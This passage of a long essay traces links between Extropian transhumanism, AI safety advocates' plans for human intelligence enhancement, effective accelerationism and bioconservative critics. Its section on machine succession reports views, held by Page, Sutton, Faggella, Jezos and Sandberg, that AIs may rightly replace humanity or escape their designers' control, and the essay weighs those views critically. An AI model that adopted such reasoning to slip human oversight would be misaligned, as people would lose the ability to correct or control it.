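The main problem with this account of a break is that Yudkowsky, its central figure, now recommends human enhancement as the way to avoid the dangers of AI. The choice between improving people and building machines goes back to *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which Extropians knew well. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the Singularity with Vinge and Yudkowsky for two weeks on the Extropians' mailing list.

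Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might come from computers, networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biology. He called improving human minds "intelligence amplification" and expected it to be much easier than pure AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. His suggestions included chess tournaments for human-computer teams and electrodes in the optic nerve.

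Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer, but reported that he hadn't. One reader of his draft pointed out that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". He also thought laws against AI were useless because somebody else would just build it first.

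Yudkowsky now disagrees with Vinge on both points. He wants the ban, and he trusts improved humans more than designed machines. His interest in enhancement dates back to at least 2002. A reader's comment under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quotes him from 9 December that year, saying he would like to see organisations pursue human intelligence enhancement if anyone would "cough up" at least $100 million a year and sort out the legal problems with the US drug regulator. Nobody was offering the money, so he had specialised in AI. More recently he summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment", as opposed to backing off to solve the problem with a clever theory.

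### Smarter people to solve alignment

The fullest case for this plan is *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment before he turned to genetics and co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project. He credits Yudkowsky with proposing human intelligence amplification (HIA) as the main way, or one of the main ways, to survive AGI, provided people first delay AGI.

His central argument is that greater intelligence should help safety more than it helps recklessness. People trying to build a powerful AI can fail many times and learn from each failure, but those trying to build a safe one may get only one attempt. They must get it right by thinking, because an experiment that revealed their mistake would also kill them. He adds that a world with millions of geniuses curing diseases would have less reason to gamble on AGI, and that researchers smart enough to see the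 danger would be less willing to build it.

Benson-Tilsen also uses an argument from the enhancement debates, and acknowledges the source. Bostrom and Ord published the "reversal test" in 2006 to answer people who opposed raising human intelligence. Under the test, opponents must say whether lowering intelligence would be an improvement. If not, they have to explain why the present level happens to be the best one. Benson-Tilsen applies this to existential risk, arguing that making people less intelligent wouldn't make them safer from AI and that today's level is unlikely to be ideal, so more intelligence would probably help. The first step is weak, because a slightly less intelligent species might take another century to build AGI, and anyone who thinks delay is valuable has some reason to count that as safer. He concedes that many of the new geniuses might go to work for AI companies, but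 replies that if a society steers its most intelligent people into building AGI, it has a problem that takes intelligence to solve.

In *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), he favours altering or selecting the genes of future children over treating adults. Researchers would grow eggs or sperm from stem cells, then select among them over several rounds or edit them. He thinks studies of living people have already identified enough of the relevant genes, whereas anyone testing a treatment on adult brains would have to wait a year for each data point. Parents also want healthy children, and the technology for avoiding disease is almost the same as that for raising intelligence.

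Critics doubt that smarter people would be safe. A commenter on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* argued that we should fear "unaligned" superintelligent humans as much as unaligned machines, and proposed giving free cognitive upgrades only to people who also accepted a moral upgrade. Others have asked why anyone afraid of smarter machines would be comfortable among people with an IQ of 300 and ordinary cravings for status. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that humans already care about other humans to some degree and that modest changes to the brain would probably leave that intact, while an AI may have learned only to produce output that people approve of. I find this reply convincing for modest changes, but less so for the large ones the plan needs.

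This programme undercuts any claim that the leading safety advocates renounced transhumanism. It is much weaker evidence that they share a project with accelerationists, because the advocates want to enhance humans instead of building superintelligence early.

### Merging with the machines

Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have backed the rival idea of linking brains to computers. Musk co-founded Neuralink in 2016 and has long argued that people will need a fast connection to machines to avoid being left behind by AI. The company started with paralysed patients, put its first implant in a person in January 2024, and raised $650 million in 2025. Altman predicted in a 2017 blog post that humans and machines would merge. His company Merge Labs launched in January 2026 with about $250 million from investors including OpenAI, and it hopes to use ultrasound and engineered molecules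 instead of implanted electrodes.

Vinge anticipated both companies in his essay. People who, like Yudkowsky, want to raise human intelligence before anyone builds superintelligence need AI companies to stop, while people who expect to merge with AI can let those companies carry on, and Musk and Altman each run one. Merging does not solve the alignment problem, because a fast connection to a machine does not give the machine good goals, and a hostile AI could attack the implant.

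Money for genetic enhancement comes mostly from people who are not trying to solve alignment. In 2025, Nucleus Genomics, which Peter Thiel's Founders Fund has backed, began offering to rank parents' embryos on traits that include predicted intelligence. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Altman and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, had invested in Preventive, which studies embryo editing as a way to prevent inherited disease. These investors may fund technology that Benson-Tilsen wants. He describes his own cause as badly neglected, and asks readers whether they would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up human intelligence amplification.

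### The objection that it would come too late

Donors have told Benson-Tilsen several times that they won't fund the genetic work because AGI is too close. The commenter who feared unaligned superhumans raised the same objection, arguing that a child enhanced today would need 20 to 25 years to become a researcher. Another commenter, replying to *HIA and X-risk part 2*, thought AGI was five to twenty years away and that enhancement would "very clearly" be slower than superintelligence.

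Benson-Tilsen concedes that genetic enhancement is almost totally useless if AGI arrives within fifteen years, so his defence depends on the chance that it doesn't. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived. The chance that it arrives between forty and fifty years from now is then 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5%. If enhanced people would make the world safe in fifty years, and more funding could bring that forward to forty, the funding would reduce the risk by about five percentage points. At a 10% yearly chance, it would reduce the risk by about one point, which he considers well worth funding.

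The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the enhanced people succeed and that funding can gain a whole decade. The result also depends on the forecast, and with a 90% chance of AGI within fifteen years, the formula yields less than 0.2 percentage points. Benson-Tilsen thinks such confidence is unwarranted because today's models mostly reproduce skills found in human data. That argument has become harder to defend as models have improved during 2026.

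Treating adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and he says he would probably join a project to do it if there were one on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without one, he expects adult methods to take decades too, since each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes in a brain might take years of research. The plan therefore depends on a long halt to AI development. In 1999 Yudkowsky had set enhancement aside because he expected nanotechnology to arrive before the enhanced children grew up and saw no way to hold it back.

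## The accelerationists' account of their origins and of their opponents

Accelerationists trace their ideas to physicists, economists and the British philosopher Nick Land, and rarely mention the Extropians. Yet much of what they wrote in 2022 and 2023 resembles what Max More posted to the Extropians' list in 1996, and some of his old friends noticed the similarity.

### The physics of e/acc

Beff Jezos and bayeslord posted the fullest early statement of effective accelerationism, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, in July 2022. "Beff Jezos" was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing and AI at Google. Journalists revealed his name in December 2023.

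The argument starts from thermodynamics. Living things take in usable energy, called free energy, and give off heat, which increases entropy (roughly, disorder). Jezos and bayeslord cite the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter in a flow of energy can rearrange itself to absorb more of it. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. They treat evolution as one case of this process and intelligence as a faster one. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" competing for resources, and so consider capitalism a form of intelligence too. e/acc aims to speed up the process and carry it into space, where most of the free energy is.

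The word "exponentially" comes from a real result, the fluctuation theorem. In its simplest form,

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

where ΔS is the entropy a process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces a lot of entropy is therefore vastly more likely than the same process running backwards, which is why eggs don't unscramble. But the theorem compares a process with its own reversal. It does not rank different futures, so it gives no reason to expect a civilisation that burns more energy over one that burns less.

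The case against regulation relies less on physics. Jezos and bayeslord borrow a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. They infer that regulators slow a society's adaptation by reducing variety, and they add that regulators use crude models of a chaotic system. The objection about crude models is serious. The argument from Fisher's theorem has a gap, because "fitness" means success at reproducing, and companies can get better at spreading without making anyone better off.

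Jezos and bayeslord also tell readers to follow the "will of the universe". A commenter under the post imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. I think the commenter is right, because even if physics did favour a certain future, that wouldn't give anyone a reason to want it.

### Andreessen and Nick Land

Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) reached a far larger audience and contains almost no thermodynamics. He argues that technology is the only perpetual source of growth, because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. Markets work, he says, because no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. He wants to raise everyone's energy use to the rich world's level and then multiply it a thousandfold, and he thinks the population could easily reach 50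 billion.

Both texts credit Land. Jezos and bayeslord cite him in a footnote on capitalism as intelligence, and Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from him. Land developed his accelerationism at Warwick University in the 1990s. He later moved to China and took up anti-democratic politics. The newsletter Ecstatic Integration calls his early theory a "nihilist version" of Californian Extropianism, because he wanted technology and capital to accelerate beyond the human.

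Andreessen kept Land's phrase and reversed its meaning. Land, in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, compares acceleration to brake failure, in which events move faster than any society can decide about them. Andreessen describes acceleration as deliberate and insists that the techno-capital machine "works for us". Vincent Lê, who announced an Aeon essay on the subject in *The No-Human Future*, thinks the techno-optimists misunderstand accelerationism.

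The word "accelerationism" came from a critic of the idea, not from Land or the transhumanists. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) recalls coining it over a decade earlier. He defines the movement as one that embraced technology to get past capitalism, and he finds few of its members left.

### The Extropian Principles beside the accelerationist texts

The closest match is an early version of the Extropians' creed, which More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, posted for newcomers to the list.

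| Subject | Extropians, 1996 | e/acc founders, 2022 | Andreessen, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | "Boundless Expansion" into the universe | Capture free energy at ever larger scales | Drive intelligence and energy "to infinity" |
| Markets | Prices carry more information than anyone could gather | Capitalism is a form of intelligence | The market is "a discovery machine" |
| Experts and regulators | No group of experts can understand and control an economy | Top-down control of a chaotic system is practically impossible | Central planners and credentialed experts are the enemy |
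| Prophets of doom | "Apocalyptic" environmentalists hallucinate catastrophe | "AGI alarmists" would freeze civilisation in place | A "demoralization campaign" has run for six decades |
| The human body | Unlimited lifespan, better brains, uploading | No particular allegiance to biology | Little beyond machines that make people more productive |

The reading lists also overlap. More and Andreessen both recommend the economist Julian Simon and the anarcho-capitalist David Friedman. More lists Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, and Andreessen includes its hero, John Galt, among his 56 "patron saints". More also recommends a book by the chemist Ilya Prigogine on how order arises from chaos, the subject on which Jezos and bayeslord base their argument.

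The accelerationists do not acknowledge borrowing any of this. Andreessen's saints include Land, Beff Jezos and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but none of the Extropy Institute's founders. Jezos and bayeslord mention transhumanism only to distinguish themselves from it, claiming that transhumanists are attached to biology and that they themselves are not. This is wrong about the Extropians, since More was already looking forward to moving personalities out of biological bodies. The passages on markets probably resemble each other because both restate the ideas of the economist Friedrich Hayek, whom Andreessen names.

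The accelerationists also resemble a version of Extropianism that More soon revised. He had switched to "Open Society" by October 1998, not in 2000, according to what he told the list at the time (More, 1998). He also renamed "Boundless Expansion" because it had suggested to many people growth for its own sake and a plan to "pave over the universe" (More, 2000). The new text, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), says that Extropians "do not pursue technological advance for its own sake".

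In every version, there is a deeper difference between Max More's goals and those of Jezos and bayeslord. More wanted longer lives and wider choices for individuals, and he objected to anyone who would coerce them for the good of the whole. Jezos and bayeslord want a larger and more intelligent civilisation, and in their argument they treat people mainly as parts of that civilisation.

The name of Verdon's company, Extropic, looks like a more direct link. Tom Bell, who wrote as T.O. Morrow, coined "extropy" in January 1988. Bell recalled on the Extropians' list that he had been researching entropy and wanted a word for movement towards greater information. Extropic designs computers for AI that exploit thermodynamics, so a physicist could have arrived at the name independently by starting from entropy. Verdon does not seem to have explained the name in public, so it is only a hint of a link.

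### The charge against AI safety

Accelerationists accuse the AI safety movement of clinging to the human form, fearing change and letting people die in the meantime, as transhumanists used to accuse bioconservatives of doing. The founding texts don't use the word "bioconservative", but the argument is recognisably the same. Jezos and bayeslord compare a human-centred view of intelligence to the belief that the sun goes round the earth. They write that human civilisation would never have emerged if every species had feared an evolutionary fork. Andreessen says that slowing AI leads to deaths, which he calls "a form of murder".

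Jezos and bayeslord use the comparison with astronomy to criticize transhumanists, whom they consider too attached to humanity. Andreessen compares his opponents to environmentalists. He lists "existential risk" beside "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "de-growth" as names for one campaign against technology, which he says has roots in communism. He does not mention cloning, embryos or the President's Council on Bioethics.

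Calling AI safety bioconservative also misdescribes Yudkowsky, its most prominent figure. Kass wanted to protect human nature as it is, whereas Yudkowsky wants to raise human intelligence and objects specifically to superintelligence. The label fits his methods better, because he wants a treaty before anyone has built a superintelligence, much as Annas and Andrews wanted one before anyone had cloned a person.

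### Where veteran Extropians stand

Extropians have been more willing than accelerationists to see the two movements as related. Giulio Prisco, who joined the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s, wrote in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) that e/acc gave him "similar vibes" and that he had looked for reasons not to adopt the label and found none.

More is friendly to e/acc but more critical of it. In a November 2024 post, which the Lifeboat Foundation republished, he summarised his essay on the movement. He wrote that e/acc has "unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism" and that its founders made errors in distinguishing themselves from transhumanists. He rejected the advice to follow the will of the universe, but judged the movement "more right than wrong". He also sketched a variant, "long/acc", that puts longevity first.

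More gave the fullest account of his views on AI risk in January 2026, when he debated Yudkowsky, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the futurist Natasha Vita-More, all veterans of the list. He argued that everyone is already dying of old age and that AGI could help, so failing to build it also means lost lives (Prisco, *An extropian festival*, Mindplex, 2026). An unsigned summary, Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), adds two of his objections. Stopping AI everywhere would take a global authoritarian regime, which he considers an existential threat to freedom. He also doubted that AIs trained differently and under different pressures would all turn against people.

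More has less faith in rapid progress than most accelerationists. In *A conversation with Max More*, Prisco found that his friend had grown more cautious about the near future and doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence. That doubt makes More's opposition to a pause easier to hold, since pausing systems that will never become superintelligent would have drawbacks and few benefits. Someone who shared his values but expected superintelligence within five years might reach a different conclusion.

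The other veterans did not take his side. Sandberg takes the risks seriously but thinks several imperfect layers of protection might be enough. Vita-More wants people to give some weight to machines' preferences instead of simply demanding obedience. Yudkowsky proposed that the United States and China agree to bomb data centres in any country that breaks a ban on superintelligence.

Yudkowsky also told the others that they had different predictions, "not value differences". This is good evidence that some safety advocates and some of their opponents want a similar future, but it comes from four people who had known one another for decades, and none of them speaks for Andreessen.

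In *The rise of AI*, the futurist David Wood (2023) objected to More's suggestion, in a 2023 essay, that humanity must either stop AI out of fear or hurry to collect its benefits.

### Machine succession

Machine succession is the idea that AIs may rightly take humanity's place. Hans Moravec gave the classic version in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which More listed among the ten books newcomers should read first. Moravec thought of intelligent robots as humanity's offspring, who would work for us for a while and then seek their own fortunes as their aged parents faded away. He could be harsh about those left behind. In *The Extropian Creed*, Ben Goertzel repeats an exchange in which Moravec replied "But I would" to someone who said they would not liken the poorest people to failed strains of reptiles.

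Max More also called humanity a transitory stage, but he expected living people to become posthuman themselves by merging with their technology. Hans Moravec thought that intelligent machines, which he saw as humanity's children, would succeed humans whether or not living people joined them.

Several prominent technologists have since defended succession. Max Tegmark recounts in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* that Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital life. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines by trial and error), argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession instead of resisting it. The writer Daniel Faggella popularised the term "worthy successor" for a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future. He excludes machines that feel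 nothing.

Jezos and bayeslord dismiss the worry behind that condition. They argue that there is no need to fear "zombie" intelligences, which think without experiencing anything, because conscious minds would outcompete them. They offer no evidence for this. The claim matters because if unconscious machines competed better, evolution would fill the universe with activity that no one could enjoy.

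Accelerationists are divided over the idea of machines taking humanity's place. Jezos considers himself a "post-humanist" and expects consciousness to move to non-biological substrates, which could mean either uploaded people or machines that replace them. Prisco believes the future belongs to machines, and wants people to treat them as "mind children" and part of humanity. Andreessen rejects the idea outright, writing that people will always be the masters of technology.

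At the 2026 debate, Sandberg offered a gentler case for giving up control of AI. He argued that natural selection optimised only for reproduction, yet humans escaped its control and came to care about much else, and that AIs might likewise develop richer values than their designers intended. Yudkowsky would not rely on this, because nature has produced horrors as well as wonders. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) treats some accelerationism as a symptom of despair. In its account, people who have always put humans at the centre of morality start to believe that machines will surpass them at everything, and some lose faith in humanity.

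### Whether e/acc is about human enhancement at all

In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres places accelerationism and effective altruism about an inch apart on a five-foot map of ideologies. Other critics think the cosmic talk is irrelevant. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, calls both philosophies a thin veneer over Silicon Valley's "same old impulses". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* argues that e/acc caught on with technologists who don't work on AI because it gave them a reply to public distrust of their whole industry. Lonsdale's friendly account, *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, similarly introduces e/acc as a counterforce to "degrowth and doomer movements".

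Andreessen's manifesto fits this explanation well. His list of common causes of death that AI could fix includes car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire, but not ageing, which More has spent his career fighting. The enemies he names include corporate environmental standards and "trust and safety", the departments that moderate content at companies like those he invests in. According to Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?*, the first issue of *Extropy* opened with the question "Do you want to be an ubermensch?", Nietzsche's word for a superman. Andreessen has a section on "Becoming Technological Supermen", but there he recommends a technical education, practical skills and experience of leading teams.

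The explanation works less well for Verdon and bayeslord, who wrote about leaving biology behind more than a year before Andreessen published. An industry grievance can explain why investors and engineers took up e/acc in 2023, but it doesn't explain why its founders wanted to move consciousness into machines.

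## Bioconservative critics, from genetic engineering to AI

Accelerationists accuse AI safety advocates of thinking like bioconservatives, but the original bioconservatives wrote mostly about embryos, drugs and old age. Some of their arguments depend on facts about children or bodies and are much weaker when applied to software. Others apply to AI almost unchanged, and religious and populist critics now make similar arguments.

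### Kass on revulsion

Leon Kass began arguing against cloning in 1967, thirty years before Dolly, when he was a young molecular biologist. He wrote to the Washington Post to answer the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had suggested cloning people to preserve superior genes. Kass later expanded his March 1997 testimony to a federal commission into his best-known essay, *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998), which makes a full case for a ban.

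Kass admits that revulsion is not an argument and that people now accept some things that used to disgust them. But he thinks that in crucial cases revulsion expresses a wisdom that nobody can fully put into words. Most people are certain that incest between a father and his daughter is wrong even if she consents, and they would distrust anyone who explained the wrong entirely by the genetic risks of inbreeding. Kass therefore puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss widespread horror as timidity.

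Kass also argues that people would always compare a clone with the person whose genes she shared, that cloning would turn having children into manufacture, so that children are "made rather than begotten", and that it would give parents a despot's control over who their child is. A friend asked him whether he would have to defend asexual reproduction if humans naturally reproduced that way and somebody invented sex. Kass replied that human life could never have arisen without sex, because only sexual animals look beyond themselves for a partner. He defends sexual reproduction because he thinks it is good, not just because it is natural, and his case depends on that judgement more than on horror at cloning.

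Revulsion is a poor guide to AI because few people shudder at a convenient chatbot, whereas the idea of a mother giving birth to her own twin seems strange at once. Kass's political argument applies better to AI. In *Preventing a Brave New World* (2001), Kass supported a bill in Congress, arguing that the "eugenic revolution" would begin once laboratories produced cloned embryos, so Congress had to act before they did. People who want to ban superintelligence before anyone builds it use the same reasoning about timing, though they fear extinction rather than the degradation Kass feared.

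### The dignity of doing things oneself

In *Beyond Therapy*, the President's Council on Bioethics made an argument that fits AI much better. The concluding chapter first covers the familiar worries about safety, fairness and freedom. The Council took unequal access seriously, but found it odd to complain that the poor would miss out on something dehumanising.

The members were more bothered by the loss of a connection between what people do and what they become. Someone who overcomes fear by facing frightening things can see how her actions changed her, while someone who takes a pill for it gets the result without understanding it. A drug that removes fear does not produce courage. The members also took examples from computing, writing that using a calculator doesn't make a person know arithmetic and asking whether a brain chip loaded with a physics textbook would make its owner know physics.

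The same reasoning, with the same limits, applies to a student who hands in an essay written by a language model. The Council accepted that a surgeon who takes a drug to steady their hands is not cheating, because the skill is still the surgeon's, and a similar exception would cover much of what people do with AI. The argument is an objection to certain uses of AI and gives no reason to stop anyone from building it.

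### Sandel, Habermas and McKibben

The Council credited the word "hyper-agency" to one of its members, Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard. It means the ambition to remake nature, including human nature, to suit our desires. In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) starts by rejecting the objections that liberals raise first. He argues that unfairness isn't what makes enhancement wrong, since some athletes have always had better genes than others. He also argues that enhancement doesn't rob children of the freedom to choose their own traits, because no child has ever had that freedom.

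Sandel thinks the real fault lies with the parents, who try to master what they should receive as a gift. He borrows the theologian William F. May's idea that parenthood teaches "openness to the unbidden". May also held that parents owe their children both a love that accepts them as they are and a love that seeks to improve them. Sandel agrees, but concedes that the duty to cultivate children complicates his case, because he has to explain why parents may give a child violin lessons but may not genetically enhance the child's musical ability.

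The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected instead to the position in which genetic enhancement puts the child. In *The Future of Human Nature*, he avoided any appeal to religion or to what is natural, and he allowed genetic changes that prevent serious disease. He worried about equality, because a daughter can argue with her parents about how they raised her but can't contest the genome they chose. New Humanist's *Getting better all the time* quotes his concern that she might suffer from "sharing authorship of her own life" with someone else, and replies that people denied a genetic change that prevents cancer and heart disease might feel just as wronged. That reply largely misses his argument, since he had exempted serious disease, but he also made damaging concessions. According to Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?*, he admitted that he had no single unanswerable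 argument and that his case would fail if an alteration widened a child's choices.

Habermas's argument barely applies to AI, because it protects a person who will one day ask who designed her. Sandel's applies more easily because he condemns an attitude, the drive to mastery, and Andreessen's wish to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity" is a pure example of it. Sandel's objection would fit Moravec's "mind children" even better, since their makers would have chosen everything about them.

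The environmental writer Bill McKibben included machines in his critique from the start. His 2003 book *Enough* attacks advanced robotics and nanotechnology, though it is mainly about genetic engineering. Its central example is a runner who, if her parents had bought her better muscles, could never know how much of a race was her own doing. McKibben proposed that rich societies could now decline further technologies of this kind. His precedents included the Amish, who consider each new technology before adopting it, and Tokugawa Japan, which largely gave up guns. Both societies were relatively closed, so they are weak evidence that competing companies and states could do the same with AI.

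### Fukuyama's changed view of machines

Francis Fukuyama worried less about machines than about biotechnology. In *Our Posthuman Future*, he compared two novels that had frightened his generation. He thought George Orwell's *1984*, which was about information technology, had got the politics wrong, because personal computers had let people watch Big Brother. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which was about biotechnology, troubled him more because nobody in it is hurt and everybody gets what they want. He wrote that information technology did "relatively few harms" and needed little regulation. He expected people to see the danger of machines that might destroy their makers and to protect themselves.

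Fukuyama's case against enhancement depends on what he called "Factor X", the quality that remains when one ignores everything accidental about a person, such as skin colour, beauty or talent. He thought this quality entitles people to equal rights. The Christian Century's reviewer listed the ingredients of Factor X as reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions, but found the list thin and asked what had become of faith, hope and love. Fukuyama insisted that Factor X was the whole combination and no single item. He argued in 2004 that good and bad traits come as a package, so that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love either, and nobody could predict what removing one trait would do to the rest. Thomas Jefferson had written that most people are not born saddled for a privileged few to ride, and Fukuyama feared that genetic engineering could make this untrue.

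Bostrom, in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, answered both Kass, whose unease he thought religious or "crypto-religious", and Fukuyama, whose grounds he accepted as secular. In a passage that Macmillan's *Francis Fukuyama* reprints for students, Bostrom denies that only beings with a human essence have value in themselves. He is right, since the suffering of animals matters, but this is less convincing as an answer to Fukuyama's political concern. Fukuyama was asking what would keep citizens equal before the law once some were visibly superior. Animals matter morally but cannot vote, so having value in itself does not guarantee a being political equality.

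AI makes Factor X harder to defend. Language models use language fluently and reason well, so machines now have some of its ingredients. If those ingredients count towards rights, Fukuyama needs to explain why they don't count when a machine has them. If emotion is the decisive ingredient, the others add little to his argument.

Fukuyama's own remarks on AI hardly use the concept of Factor X. In July 2025 the podcaster Joseph Walker, in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, asked him to apply the old book to artificial general intelligence. According to McAuley's *Public ideas*, Fukuyama played down the more extravagant predictions and thought that the power to manipulate living things might matter more than AI in the long run. That is close to his position in 2002. But in *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, he discusses AI as an existential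 threat and warns that people will hand machines too much authority. He has changed his mind about which machines are easy to control. His reason comes from the study of government, where delegating power is an old problem, and does not depend on Factor X.

Fukuyama's attack on fatalism is the part of his 2002 book that applies best to AI. People told him that nobody could stop a technology, because banned researchers would move abroad. He replied that governments already restrict biological weapons and experiments on human subjects, and that murder should stay illegal even though some people get away with it. Campaigners for a halt to superintelligence need the same answer, and they face the same difficulty, since a ban that a few countries ignore may protect nobody.

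### The New Atlantis after 2023

The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative institute in Washington, launched The New Atlantis in 2003. The magazine's first issue carried an essay on AI and human nature by the political scientist Charles Rubin. He wrote a chapter on dignity and the future of man for a 2008 volume from the President's Council, which The New Atlantis republished. So *Beyond Therapy* neglected AI more because the Council's assignment was biotechnology than because its allies had overlooked the subject.

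The New Atlantis has been more sceptical of acceleration than hostile to AI. *Accelerating to Where?*, published in the magazine in early 2024, reviews *The Conservative Futurist* by James Pethokoukis, a conservative at the American Enterprise Institute who wants rapid progress in AI, biotechnology, energy and space. The reviewer finds many of his proposals sensible but objects to his philosophy. Pethokoukis divides people into "Up Wing" optimists and "Down Wing" pessimists, terms he openly takes from the transhumanist FM-2030, who published *Up-Wingers* in 1973.

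The reviewer thinks this division leaves out politics. Pethokoukis treats religious conservatives' horror at *Brave New World* as an aversion to risk, when they object to the kind of society it depicts. The reviewer wants conservatives to decide what to do about surveillance, AI-generated pornography, artificial wombs and uploading, and how technology might strengthen traditions they value. Kass made much the same complaint about bioethicists in 1998, when he said they had reduced large moral questions to small ones about procedure. Both critics are better at identifying neglected questions than at answering them.

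### Pope Leo XIV on transhumanism

The Catholic Church has given the older arguments their largest new audience. Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, devotes a chapter to technology, domination and AI that discusses transhumanism and posthumanism as "underlying narratives". Posthumanism here is roughly the belief that human beings have no fixed or privileged place. Kass and Fukuyama had treated transhumanism as a programme for changing bodies. Because Leo treats it as a set of stories behind AI, it becomes relevant even to people who will never use genetic engineering.

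Leo then discusses human limits, the heart, and grace, which he calls the authentic "more than human". He therefore shares transhumanists' hope that people can become more than they are, but as a Christian he believes this comes from God, while Max More believes it comes from engineering. An atheist can accept Leo's warnings about AI without this theology, but would then need another reason to respect human limits.

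Leo's language resembles Sandel's. In March 2026, two months before Leo signed the encyclical, the Vatican's *Quo vadis, humanitas* discussed "the gift of life" in the face of transhumanism, and the need to shape one's identity starting from the body one is given. The resemblance probably exists because bioethicists had long borrowed from the churches. Sandel took "openness to the unbidden" from a theologian, and Kass's contrast between begetting and making echoes the Nicene Creed, which calls Christ "begotten, not made". The Vatican had also published *Donum Vitae*, "The Gift of Life", in 1987, opposing much reproductive technology.

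On economics, Leo goes well beyond Kass's Council, whose members asked who could afford enhancement but gave less attention to who would own the technology. He signed the encyclical on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour and capital, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He calls for people to "disarm" AI, which the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* explains as freeing it from monopoly and opening it to public debate. The centre also places the encyclical in a recent run of Catholic warnings about transhumanism.

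Popes usually leave such presentations to cardinals, but Leo presented this one himself on 25 May. According to Wikipedia's *Magnifica Humanitas* article, the AI experts there included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His presence is good evidence that the Vatican and a leading AI company are in contact, but it isn't evidence that they agree about transhumanism.

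### Allen and Bannon

Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, employs a "transhumanism editor" on his programme *War Room*. Joe Allen took the job in 2021 and published *Dark Aeon* in 2023, with a foreword by Bannon. Allen treats transhumanism as a rival religion whose believers look to machines for salvation. Bannon adds a class argument that a few technology billionaires will upgrade themselves and leave everyone else as serfs. Hughes's 2005 diagram left the corner for populists who oppose enhancement unlabelled, and Bannon fits well there.

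Two older traditions might lie behind them. One was Kass's circle of professors, who argued from Aristotle, Genesis and Huxley and advised a president. The other was apocalyptic and grew up on Christian websites and talk radio. Tom Horn, a retired minister, founded Raiders News Network in 1999 and taught that Satan would use genetic engineering and AI to produce nephilim, demonic hybrids of angels and humans. He accused transhumanists of replacing the worship of God with the worship of man. Infowars, Alex Jones's outlet, carried a story about a United Nations plan for a transhumanist future in which man is obsolete.

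*War Room* is closer to the apocalyptic tradition in its medium, its audience and its choice of enemy, a global elite with a hidden plan for everyone else. Allen's charge of false religion is also closer to Horn's than to anything in *Beyond Therapy*. But he relies heavily on what transhumanists have published, and his argument doesn't depend on nephilim. The two traditions also overlapped. From 2002, a network of Christian conservative bioethics groups, including the Ethics and Public Policy Center, added transhumanism to causes such as abortion and stem cells, so a churchgoing listener could have heard the warning from both traditions.

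Allen and Bannon resemble Horn and Kass in tone and target, but we would need Allen or Bannon to credit Horn or Kass as a source to show borrowing. Most likely, they inherited an audience that already distrusted transhumanists and updated the threat from genetic hybrids to AI. Kass's arguments about procreation play little part in this.

### Is "human nature" too vague?

Critics have long replied that "human nature" can't be the basis for a law, and the bioconservatives supplied some of the best evidence. The President's Council on Bioethics conceded in 2003 that nature's gifts include smallpox, malaria and cancer, so respect for what is given is no guide to which gifts to refuse. A later paper for the council observed that people invoke dignity on opposite sides of the same question, such as whether a patient with early Alzheimer's disease may stop taking his heart medicine in order to die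 sooner.

AI produces similar cases. Suppose a lonely widower talks to an AI companion every evening. People are social by nature, so the companion may be meeting a real need, or it may be a false substitute for human company that keeps him from seeking out other people. Both arguments start from the same view of human nature, and a legislator who accepts that view still doesn't know whether to ban the product, label it or leave it alone.

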